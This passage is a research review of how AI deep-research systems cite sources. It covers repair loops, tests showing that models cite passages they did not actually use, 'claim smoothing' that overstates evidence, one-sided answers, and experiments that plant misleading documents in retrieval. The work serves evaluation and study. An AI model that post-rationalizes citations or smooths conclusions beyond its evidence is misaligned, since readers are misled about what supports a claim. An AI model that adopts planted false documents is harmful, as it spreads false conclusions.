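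Zhan and colleagues also found that systems relied heavily on what they retrieved early and made much less use of later pages, even when those pages were more relevant. This could explain why some early errors persist, because a system can't correct them once it has stopped using new evidence.

Their conclusion that systems prefer information that many passages repeat is less certain. They sorted the retrieved passages into groups with similar content and found that systems ignored 83.6% of small groups and 74.4% of large ones of comparable relevance. But a group counts as used if the system uses any passage in it, so larger groups have more chances to be counted. If each passage had an independent 5% chance of use, a system would ignore 86% of groups of three and 74% of groups of six, even with no preference for repeated information.

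Zhan and colleagues found that the patterns persisted when they gave a system a stronger model, and they recommend correcting errors early in the process. Hirsch and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that the model's strength largely determines which errors occur. Both could be right if a stronger model invents less but is still poor at tracking which page each fact came from.

### Two small changes to AI-Q

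Hirsch and colleagues used their results to choose two repairs for AI-Q and tested each separately on 50 questions. AI-Q's researchers normally give the orchestrator a written note followed by raw excerpts from the cited pages. One repair deleted the note and kept the excerpts, because the excerpts were the most reliable text in the system and the notes were the least reliable. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

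| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without a clear effect on quality. The figures after ± are standard errors, however, and they are large compared with the gains. If the results for the original and the excerpts were independent, the difference of 5.2 points would have a standard error of

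√(3.9² + 4.1²) ≈ 5.7

so the gain could be due to chance. All versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question might give a more precise estimate. The 6.5-point gain in precision from using excerpts is somewhat firmer, with a standard error of about 3.6 by the same calculation.

The instruction changed the kinds of error the orchestrator made. Sentences without a citation fell from 48% of its errors to 13%. All citation errors together fell only from 70% to 60%, so the share of errors from sentences that relied on uncited notes or had incomplete citations must have roughly doubled, from 22% to 47%. With the instruction, the model evidently cited something more often, but it still often failed to cite everything a sentence needed. The researcher's share of final errors also rose, from 14.8% to 23.0%, as expected when the last stage improves and the earlier ones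 don't.

The excerpts are easy to try because the system already has them. They can leave out a qualification that appears elsewhere on the page, though only 3.8% of AI-Q's excerpts failed a check against the full page. Hirsch and colleagues didn't test the two repairs together.

### Drafting, checking and revising

Both repairs try to prevent errors before the model writes. ClaimWriter does so more thoroughly by writing from claims that stay linked to their sources. A system can also let the model write a draft and then correct it:

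1. A model drafts a section from its sources.
2. A checker compares each sentence with the pages it cites.
3. For each sentence that fails, the system changes the wording, replaces the citation or deletes the sentence.
4. The system checks the new version, and stops when nothing fails or it reaches a set number of rounds.

The lighthouse sentence says that electric light arrived in 1928 and extended the range to 18 miles, but it cites only the harbour board's minutes. A good revision would also cite the pilots' handbook for the range, and would remove the claim that electric light extended it, because neither source supports that.

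*SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system for writing fact-checking articles that divides the repair of unsupported claims between two components. A language model acts as editor and rewrites, re-cites or removes weak sentences. A second component then looks for evidence for any factual sentence that has no citation. It finds similar passages using embeddings, but adds a citation only if an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, is sufficiently confident that the passage supports the sentence. The entailment check avoids the main weakness of matching by similarity alone, which tends to attach the closest passage whether or not it supports the sentence.

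The same component removes a citation if the remaining ones still support the sentence and the removed source adds little. This rule resembles the definition of an irrelevant citation in the standard precision measure, so it should raise the precision score without changing the article's text. The rule may also remove a second source that independently confirms an important fact.

#### OpenScholar

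OpenScholar is a well-known system with such a loop. The model drafts an answer, writes feedback on the draft and uses the feedback to revise it. The system answers scientific questions from 45 million open-access papers. Asai (2024) introduced it in November 2024, and the paper about it appeared in *Nature* in February 2026.

According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts. Sixteen scientists compared its answers with those of subject experts and preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time, and those of another version 70% of the time. UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar* reports that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, invented 78% to 90% of its citations. That comparison is out of date, because current models with web search rarely cite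 papers that don't exist.

The preferences are also weak evidence about the citations. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that the two versions wrote 1,447 and 706 words on average, while the experts wrote 424. The paper attributes the preference mainly to the greater breadth and depth of the longer answers. Readers might have preferred those answers just as much if the system had never checked its draft.

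According to Nature Asia (2026), OpenScholar's developers think systems of this kind can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature. Ai2, one of the two institutions that built OpenScholar, describes DR Tulu as the continuation of this work in *Now in Nature* (2026). DR Tulu searches in many steps and writes longer reports, and it is one of the systems whose citations became less reliable when they revised their own work.

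#### DataSTORM

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DataSTORM*, apply the loop to longer reports. DataSTORM comes from the Stanford group that built STORM, and it combines web research with questions to a large database. It writes the final report in five stages:

1. It plans the sections and assigns evidence to each.
2. It drafts each section from its assigned evidence.
3. It splits the draft at the citations, and a model flags every claim that the cited source doesn't adequately support.
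4. It revises each section using these criticisms.
5. It joins the sections and polishes the whole report.

One of the researchers checked 50 numerical claims from 18 finished reports on armed conflict against the database results they cited. Of these, 43 were correct, 5 were wrong and 2 were unclear. A 10% error rate after a built-in check is not reassuring, but with so few claims the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

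In the same test, the researcher found no case in which the database query was wrong, though three were unclear. This suggests that most of the errors came from turning a correct table into a sentence, or from later revision and polishing. Claim-locked reporting gives this step to an ordinary program.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSTORM without three of its other parts but never without the checking step, so it is unclear how much checking lowers the error rate. GPT-5.1 both drafted and checked the reports, so it may have missed its own misreadings. Using one model for both jobs is even riskier with small models. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) cites earlier research in which small models could correct themselves only with a strong external checker.

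#### Auditable AI scientists

Some systems propose a research idea, run experiments and write up the results. A claim in these reports may depend on a published paper, the system's own code or an experiment. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, XCIENTIST, which writes, audits and repairs its reports in a loop.

The auditing model scores each article out of 100, with the most weight on faithfulness to the sources. It searches the project files to check that the functions, settings and file paths in the article exist. It also checks that the system has a copy of every cited paper and searches that copy for the claims attributed to the paper. If a paper is missing or the model can't confirm a citation, the article loses 20 points. The repairing model must verify each reported problem before changing anything, which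 should reduce the damage from false alarms. Auditing and repair repeat until the score exceeds 90 or three rounds are complete.

Wang and colleagues say that the score doesn't guarantee the truth of every claim. An article can pass with a false sentence if the rest is good enough, and it can leave the loop with a low score after the third round. For its literature reviews, XCIENTIST uses DeepSurvey, which has a stricter check. DeepSurvey tests the citations after each paragraph and, if it finds an error, rewrites the paragraph using a record of the error.

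Wang and colleagues compared XCIENTIST with three other AI scientists on three research tasks. An automatic audit examined claims that relied on earlier literature:

| System | Claims | Don't match the source | Can't be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 103 | 1 | 12 |
| Three other systems together | 59 | 6 | 34 |

Most of the difference comes from claims that the audit couldn't verify, which aren't necessarily wrong. When a stronger model with web access re-examined all 172 unverified claims from the other systems, including claims about code and experiments, it found support for 113 and a mismatch for 34. XCIENTIST's main advantage was therefore its better records, which let an auditor find the evidence. The comparison doesn't show how much the repair loop contributed, and each system made different claims.

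A stricter rule is to block publication until every claim passes. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports applying such a rule to its own text. A program required an exact quotation from the source for every figure taken from outside research. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed, although a careful author had written them after reading the papers. The source contradicted one, and the other four were broader than the evidence. The final text had 26 claims, of which 25 passed and one was the author's own illustrative arithmetic, labelled as such. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that even careful writing is worth checking.

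### What a checking loop misses

A checker can only test a citation if it can open the source and find the relevant passage. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026), a tool that checks the references in scientific manuscripts, found an open full text for only 57.6% of them. In tests where it had the text, it located the right evidence 98% of the time in abstracts but only 68% in complete papers. If both rates held for the same set of references, it would find the evidence in the full paper for about 39% of them. A loop that deletes every claim it can't confirm would then remove many claims that their sources support.

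Some systems read only the abstracts of cited papers. *ScientistOne* (2026) automatically drops claims marked as unsourced and asks a model whether the cited paper's abstract supports each cited claim. This is fast, but many details and qualifications appear only in the body of a paper. An abstract might say that a treatment worked when the results section shows that it worked only in younger patients.

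What a checker catches also depends on which text it reads. In the Space Force example, the orchestrator's sentence agreed with the researcher's note, and the note agreed with the search summary. A checker that compared the report with the notes would have passed the sentence, because only the original pages show that the plan was invented.

Even the original page may be wrong. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a repair step that looks for independent evidence on a report's most important claims, then keeps, corrects, qualifies or removes each one. But it searches the same environment as the original research, so it may find the same misleading pages again if they dominate the results. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool that checks cited papers against a list of about 60,000 retractions, searches them for internal contradictions and checks whether their own references exist.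 These checks would expose some unreliable sources, but not an ordinary mistake in a paper that is consistent and has not been retracted.

Checking one sentence at a time also misses inconsistencies between sentences. DataSTORM's database queries sometimes used different definitions of "political violence" or counted events over different periods. Two numbers can each match their own query and still not be comparable. A separate component compares the queries before the writing begins. In a test on ten topics, it raised the share of consistent definitions from about 41% to 55%.

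Omissions are harder to detect because the loop has no sentence to check when a plan leaves out part of the request or when the system retrieves an important exception and never uses it. Finding these omissions requires comparing the report with the original request and all the evidence collected, as Zhan and colleagues do.

The loop can't catch errors introduced after its last check. DataSTORM polishes the report after verifying and revising its sections, and other systems have lost citations while making far smaller changes. Repeating the sentence check on the finished text would catch some of these losses but would require another pass through the sources.

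## Does a citation show that the model used the source?

A citation doesn't necessarily show that the model used the source. The model may form its answer first, often from memory, and then cite a passage that fits, which is called post-rationalization. In 2026 experiments on small open models, fewer than one claim in five showed signs of it, but nobody has a reliable way to detect it in a finished text.

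Suppose the harbour board's minutes date the electric light at the fictional Carrow Point lighthouse to 1928, and a local history in the model's training data gives the same year. The model writes:

> Carrow Point changed to electric light in 1928 (1).

Citation recall and precision are both perfect whether the model read the year in the minutes or produced it from memory and then cited the minutes. More careful checking doesn't show which happened, because the sentence matches the source in both cases.

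To test whether the model took the year from the minutes or from memory, an experimenter can change it in the minutes from 1928 to 1931 and ask again. If the model now writes 1931, it used the minutes, but if it still writes 1928, the year probably came from memory.

### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues argued in 2024 that support and source use need separate tests. They treat a citation as a model's explanation of its own answer, and research on such explanations had already shown that a plausible one can misdescribe how the model reached its result. They derived two conditions that a faithful citation should meet:

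- If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or get the information elsewhere.
- If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

They tested the second condition on Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model for writing cited answers from retrieved documents. The model answered real questions from the Natural Questions data set, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the same question again. They counted how often the model cited the altered document when its new answer repeated the phrase.

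| Document that received the phrase | Cited afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12 |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 57 |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55 |

The experiment covered only one model. Also, a document that the model already cites for one statement may well appear in the new answer without any planted phrase, so some of the 55% could be unrelated to the planting.

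### A control, and agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment in September 2026 with the missing control. They ran the same documents without the planted words and subtracted:

effect of planting = share cited with the words − share cited without them

For documents that the model had already cited for something else, planting words did not raise the citation rate. Counting any citation, the model cited 79% to 90% of the altered documents, but it cited 100% in the control without planted words, because the experiment had selected documents that the model was already citing. The control rate was 0.2% for random documents. It was zero for relevant but uncited documents, because removing the words restored the original input and the original answer.

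In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

They also tested whether reinforcement learning helps by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with three search agents that other groups had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. The table shows how often a claim's citation moved to a relevant but previously uncited passage after planting.

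| Data set | Base model (%) | Search-R1 (%) | ReSearch (%) | R-Search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan say that roughly one in seven of the base model's citations on Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful. That figure fits two of the three data sets, but the rate across all three is 13% (145 of 1,123 claims).

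The training didn't help. The only statistically significant difference was an increase of 3 points for R-Search on RAGTruth. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, so a smaller improvement is still possible. The result is unsurprising, because the rewards never depended on whether a citation was right. It may not apply to agents that do their own searches, since all four models received the same five passages and could not look for more.

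The meaning of a moved citation is less clear. After planting, the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following instructions when it cites that one. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the cases by hand. The test does show that a model can change its citation without changing its answer, but it does not show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read Ledger's name in the right article both times.

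### Changing a fact in the sources

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the other condition, whether the model used the passages, in November 2026. Their method was much like the lighthouse example. They picked a date or other number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the model again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. They discarded cases where the new answer contained neither value.

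One model was asked when the Seljuk Empire began and was given passages edited to give the year as 1866. It still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages. When the same model was given passages edited to date the first iPhone to 1967, it wrote that Apple released the phone on June 29, 1967. That date is plainly wrong, but the citation is faithful because the model took the year from the passages.

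The next table gives the results on ASQA, a set of factual questions with more than one correct answer. The last two columns show how often the models cited a source for each kind of claim.

| Model | Claims from memory (%) | Memory claims with a citation (%) | Passage claims with a citation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5 | 44 | 53 |
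| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

The four larger models were about as likely to cite a source for information from their training as for information from the retrieved text, so a citation doesn't indicate whether the model used the source.

The rates were higher when the edit moved the date further. With a shift of two to five years, 4.6% of claims came from memory for the 7-billion model and 8.5% for the 14-billion model. With a shift of 120 to 200 years, the figures were 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting a wildly wrong date is reasonable, so the smaller shifts probably give the better estimate. In about a quarter of the 14-billion model's cases, the output included both the false value and the real one, with a note that the source looked wrong.

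These rates are much lower than the 12% to 57% found in the 2024 test. Abbas and colleagues point out that the two tests measure different things and that the 2024 test created conditions meant to provoke the behaviour. The rates are also sensitive to small flaws in a test. The first version of their test left the original value in the passage titles, where the model could read it, and this roughly doubled the measured rates.

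They then tried to find the memory claims without editing anything, but four entailment models did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because a model picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the edited passages no longer contained the remembered value and a good checker should have detected the mismatch. The failure shows how poorly these small checkers handle numbers.

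A better signal came from comparing the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, this signal ranked them correctly about 79% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. But it mainly measures whether the model can produce the value from memory. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the values without any passages, yet only 13% of those claims came from memory when it had the passages. At best, 45% of the claims the detector flagged as coming from memory actually did.

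### Tracing sentences to training data

When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for the possible origin of a sentence. Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, did this for several open models. For each sentence, a program found the five most similar training documents, and an entailment model checked whether any of them, or any retrieved document, supported it. These are examples from Pythia 12B, a model from 2023:

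| Sentence, shortened | Support in retrieved documents | Support in training data |
|---|---|---|
| The Brisbane Broncos last won a premiership in 2006. | Yes | No |
| The Sagrada Família will be finished in 2026. | No | Yes |
| The rivers in Eden were the Pishon, Gihon, Tigris and Euphrates. | Yes | Yes |
| The Pacific connects to the Atlantic via the Gulf of California. | No | No |

Only about 44% of Pythia's sentences had support in at least one of the two places. Even among sentences from answers that included a correct fact, nearly half had support in neither. That share fell to about 25% for the much larger Falcon 180B, which still mixed facts with inventions. For example, it correctly listed Brazil's five World Cup wins, then added that Germany had won as many.

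About a quarter of Pythia's sentences had support in both places, and for these the method can't determine which source the model used. The share with support in neither is probably somewhat too high, because the search could miss the right training document. Stolfo also tested each document separately, so a sentence that combined two sources could be counted as unsupported. These models are now outdated, but the newest models in the 2026 finance audit also made true claims that nothing in their records supported.

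### Removing passages

A more direct way to measure source use is to remove a passage and see how much less likely the model's answer becomes. For a passage d, the score is

log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except d)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. ContextCite, a widely used variant from 2024, removes many random combinations of passages and estimates each one's effect from the results.

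A high score is good evidence that the passage mattered, but a low score is ambiguous because the same information may be available elsewhere. If the minutes and a newspaper both date the new light to 1928, removing only one of them changes little. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines this problem in long documents, which often repeat the same fact.

Memory causes the same difficulty. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained open models on a set of documents, then gave them a mix of passages from that set and new ones. The four attribution methods they tested ranked the same passages differently before and after the training. When the researchers used the scores to tell familiar passages from new ones, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

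### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) read the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. In one test, each of 400 questions with long answers came with 15 excerpts from a long document. They hid the excerpts that different methods picked and measured how much less likely the model's answer became, compared with hiding random excerpts. Larger numbers mean the hidden excerpts mattered more.

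| Method of choosing excerpts | Whole answer, two hidden | One sentence, one hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Similar embeddings | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| The model's own citations | 0.184 | 0.349 |
| OmniTrace | 0.351 | 0.376 |
| Removing each excerpt in turn | 0.368 | 0.404 |

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's citations for whole answers were a poor guide to what it had used, but its citations for single sentences were nearly as good a guide as OmniTrace and much better than similarity. The model added these citations after answering, so the result may not hold for citations written along with the text. It still suggests that models' citations often point to something they used.

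van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the decision to cite in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them made the model start a citation. A match between a name in the question and the same name in the document, such as "Uganda", had a strong influence. The model's internal representation of the answer did not have a decisive one.

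Strengthening the components involved restored over 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers. This suggests that partly separate mechanisms determine what the model answers and whether it cites a source, though van Dort and Heuss did not trace how it produces the answer. They studied one small model, mostly with a single document at a time.

Presentation can also affect citations. *CITECHOICE* (2026) reports that search agents cited a document more often when it had a more structured layout. Part of the increase came from citations for evidence that other sources also contained, even though the answers included that evidence about as often as before.

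Some systems record source use during writing, so it doesn't have to be measured afterwards. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) describes a system that builds long answers by applying explicit steps to source sentences, and the record of those steps becomes the citation. Slobodkin and colleagues' method, which selects the evidence first, works similarly. The model can still draw on its memory when it carries out a step, but there is much less text to check.

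### Does it matter to the reader?

Whether the model used the source mostly doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know if the electric light arrived in 1928. The minutes give the year, and they are equally good evidence whether the model read them before or after it produced its answer. Human authors also look up references for things they already know. Researchers distinguish *corroborative* attribution, which identifies a source that confirms a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which identifies a source that influenced it. A reader who is checking a fact needs only corroborative attribution.

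There are also limits to what a model can answer from memory. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared search agents on 366 hard questions where some found the key evidence and others didn't. Those that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Models can answer more from memory when the questions are easier. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model with no retrieval gave exactly the right answer to 36.65% of 3,869 benchmark questions.

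Khan and Bhuyan argue the opposite, that post-rationalization defeats the check a careful reader would make. Their Joker example doesn't quite show this, since anyone who read the whole cartoon summary would see that it has nothing to do with the film. But a model that starts from an answer and looks for sources that support it may pass over one that contradicts it, and the reader then sees one supporting citation and no sign of the conflict.

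Source use matters most when a source changes. Suppose the harbour board corrects its minutes, and the electric light now dates from 1929. An editor finds every sentence that cites the minutes and has the system rewrite it. This can fail in two ways:

- The model remembers 1928 and writes it again, now citing a document that gives 1929.
- Another sentence took its date from the minutes but cites a newspaper, so the editor never finds it.

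The test by Abbas and colleagues closely resembles the first case, although their new values were false. Even when the dates changed only slightly, the two models they tested kept the old value in 4.6% and 8.5% of cases. *Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory* (2026) describes a search agent that must discard or regenerate everything that depends on revised evidence. This works only if the recorded links match what each claim actually depends on.

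### From short answers to long documents

Most of this evidence comes from short answers to factual questions, and none of these studies measures source use across a report with several sections, so the rates may not hold for long documents. Khan and Bhuyan found the lowest rates on RAGTruth, which had the longest answers, but its sources were also web pages instead of Wikipedia, so length may not be the reason. Abbas and colleagues tried one set of questions that call for long explanations, but only 132 of 800 answers contained a number they could change. Of the 89 usable results, four came from memory.

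A model probably relies on memory more in some sections than in others. A background section often covers well-known facts that the model could write without sources, while a section on a small lighthouse depends much more on what the system retrieved. A single rate of reliance on memory for the whole report would hide this difference.

Long reports are also harder to test. Their sources repeat one another, which makes removal scores less informative. In a deep research system, the model that writes the final text may see only another model's notes, so changing a web page tests the whole system, not just that model. The change could also lead the system to run different searches, which would make the two reports differ for reasons unrelated to the citation. A tester could avoid that problem by altering one fact in the sources already collected and having the model rewrite one section from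 them, but this would test only the altered facts.

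## Can a document mislead when every sentence has support?

A report can cite a supporting source for every sentence and still give a false picture. It may leave out conflicting evidence, present only one side of a debate, or rely on a source that is wrong. In a 2026 test of seven systems, 23% to 93% of main conclusions lacked an important qualification, depending on the system and the set of questions.

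### Five studies, one conclusion

Suppose five invented studies ask whether shipwrecks became rarer after lighthouses changed from oil to electric light. Studies 1, 2 and 3 found fewer wrecks, and studies 4 and 5 found no difference. A system reads all five and writes:

> Electric light reduced shipwrecks (1)(2)(3).

Citation recall and precision are both 100%, because each cited study supports the sentence. Here is a fairer version:

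> Three of five studies found fewer shipwrecks after the change to electric light, and two found no difference (1)(2)(3)(4)(5).

This also scores 100% on both measures, so the scores don't distinguish the two sentences. If a stricter rule required every cited source to support the whole sentence by itself, the fair version could even have five errors and the misleading one none.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, compare each claim with each source separately. For every claim, they calculate

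contradicting sources / (supporting sources + contradicting sources)

The first sentence scores 2/5, or 0.4. The second scores 0, because a source that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it. They also gave three models 100 questions whose sources disagreed. About half of the claims in the answers had sources on both sides, and asking for balance barely helped. With the most insistent instructions, the share fell from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B.

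Besides counting the sources, a good report would say whether Studies 4 and 5 are much larger than the others or cover a different kind of coast.

### Claim smoothing

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, study this problem in full reports. A claim is *smoothed* if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of that evidence supports it, and it is still stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. Their measure, SmoothScore, works in four steps:

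1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, along with any hedges.
2. One agent searches every document the report cites for evidence in favor of each conclusion. Another searches the same documents for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
3. A model sorts the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point appear together.
4. A judge model decides how much the conclusion would have to change to match the evidence.

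The score runs from 1 (no change) to 5 (replace the conclusion). A 2 means a caveat is missing, a 3 means the scope or certainty needs revision, and a 4 means the conclusion should be much narrower or openly mixed. The table shows the results for 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Score of 3 or more (%) | Score of 4 or 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 28.9 | 3.2 |
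| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5 | 3.6 |
| QUEST | 55.2 | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5 | 6.2 |
| DR Tulu | 61.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4 | 35.3 |

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims by hand, and one of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. That researcher's scores also differed less between systems, averaging 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, compared with the judge's 1.71 and 3.04.

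Some smoothed claims presented a partial result as a final one. One report stated that a method for training a model across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in their data, but the evidence showed only that the method reduces it. Another report combined three ways of making a model more efficient and claimed the benefits of all three together, though no source had tested the combination. Wikipedia editors objected to similar invented connections in STORM's articles.

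One likely cause is that the systems read very little of what they cite. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied mostly on search results. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore tested both models with the full text of their cited documents, with instructions to match each conclusion to the strength of its evidence, or with the two combined. The table shows the share of claims that scored 3 or more.

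| Version | Luna (%) | Sonnet 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4 | 60.9 |
| Instructions only | 25.7 | 44.2 |
| Full documents only | 23.4 | 50.7 |
| Both | 12.1 | 25.1 |

Together, the two changes removed more than half of the smoothing. That some remained is consistent with a test by Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* They gave three tools all 102 articles from a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. They told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. When asked where the literature agreed, all three still wrote with more confidence than the articles justified, and one claimed "absolute consensus".

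SmoothScore can also miss problems because it uses only the documents that a report cites. If the shipwreck report never cites studies 4 and 5, the measure may not detect anything wrong.

### One-sided answers

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audit answers with two tables that have a row for each statement and a column for each source. One table records which sources a statement cites, and the other records which sources support it, according to a judge model. Here are both tables combined for three statements from the shipwreck report:

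| Statement | (1) | (2) | (3) | (4) | (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric light reduced shipwrecks | cited, supports | cited, supports | cited, supports | – | – |
| Electric lamps cost less to run | cited | – | – | supports | – |
| Crews saw the new lights from farther away | – | supports | cited, supports | – | – |

*Citation accuracy* is the share of citations that point to a supporting source, here 4 out of 5. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of supporting sources that the statements cite, here 4 out of 6. Every statement counts as supported because at least one listed source supports it, although the statement about cost cites the wrong source.

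The tables don't show that studies 4 and 5 contradict the first statement, because a contradicting source gets the same empty cell as an irrelevant one. For debates, DeepTRACE therefore adds a separate test that labels each statement as for, against or neutral. An answer is *one-sided* unless it has statements both for and against.

The 168 debate questions come from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. The table shows results from August 2025 for five deep research products, which newer versions have since replaced. The last column covers all 303 questions, including 135 from experts in various fields, and counts only statements relevant to the question.

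| System | One-sided answers (%) | One-sided and very confident (%) | Unsupported statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 15.2 | 12.5 |
| You.com | 63.1 | 19.6 | 74.6 |
| Perplexity | 63.1 | 5.6 | 97.5 |
| Gemini | 80.1 | 11.2 | 53.6 |
| Copilot | 94.8 | 0.0 | 90.2 |

GPT-5 had by far the fewest unsupported statements, but more than half of its answers to debate questions were one-sided. Copilot's answers were almost all one-sided but never very confident, so a cautious tone doesn't show that an answer is balanced.

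The figures on unsupported statements are rough. The judge's decisions had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels, and about 15% of the cited pages were unreadable, which may have made some supported statements look unsupported.

The questions also invited one-sided answers. One asks why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and a system that lists reasons is doing what the user asked. But GPT-5 also gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, so two people with opposite views could each receive a report that supported their view. The test is also lenient, because it counts an answer with 40 statements for and one against as balanced.

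The selection of sources can also tilt a report when nobody has asked a leading question. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) compares reviews that one model wrote from different selections of the same 280 papers. The reviews ranged from mainstream and politically neutral to critical and post-colonial, though the researchers had intended neither.

The selection sometimes depends on which pages a system can open. In a separate part of their study, Al Kalbani and colleagues had five tools search for the 102 articles. Together, the tools found 78% of those published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. After the researchers logged in to a university library, one tool's total rose from 42 to 82 and another's from 15 to 79. A report written without that access could cite its sources accurately and still neglect the older research.

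### Misleading sources

A report can also represent its sources fairly and still be wrong because a source is wrong. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tests this by adding documents that argue for false conclusions to the material a system could retrieve for each of 100 research tasks. The researchers used two open-source systems with three models each, and counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

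No report reached the false conclusion without the added documents, but an average of 54.7% did with a single misleading document. Adding more made little difference to these systems, but for Gemini Deep Research the rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

The timing of misleading documents mattered more than their number. In tests with several such documents, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion when the documents were present from the start, compared with 85.5% when they were added just before the final writing. A system that receives a bad source early has more chances to find evidence against it.

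The study kept only documents that five models, including the three it tested, had identified as false when they checked each one separately with web search. The tested models still accepted many of the false conclusions when writing a long report. The researchers supplied the documents instead of waiting for a search to find them, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

A citation check passes such a report because the misleading page does support the sentence. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 15 pairs of claims, each pair containing a true claim and a false one, each backed by a source. As the researchers replaced more of the true claims with false ones, the citation score from DeepResearch Bench stayed the same, but the score from a second check, which searched for independent evidence, fell.

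Outdated sources cause the same problem. For 20 fast-changing topics, Ben Avraham and colleagues compared current reports with reports limited to what was known in January 2025. DeepResearch Bench scored the current reports 50.02 for comprehensiveness and the outdated ones 50.04. On a checklist that a model built from fresh searches, the current reports scored 79.35 and the outdated ones 44.80.

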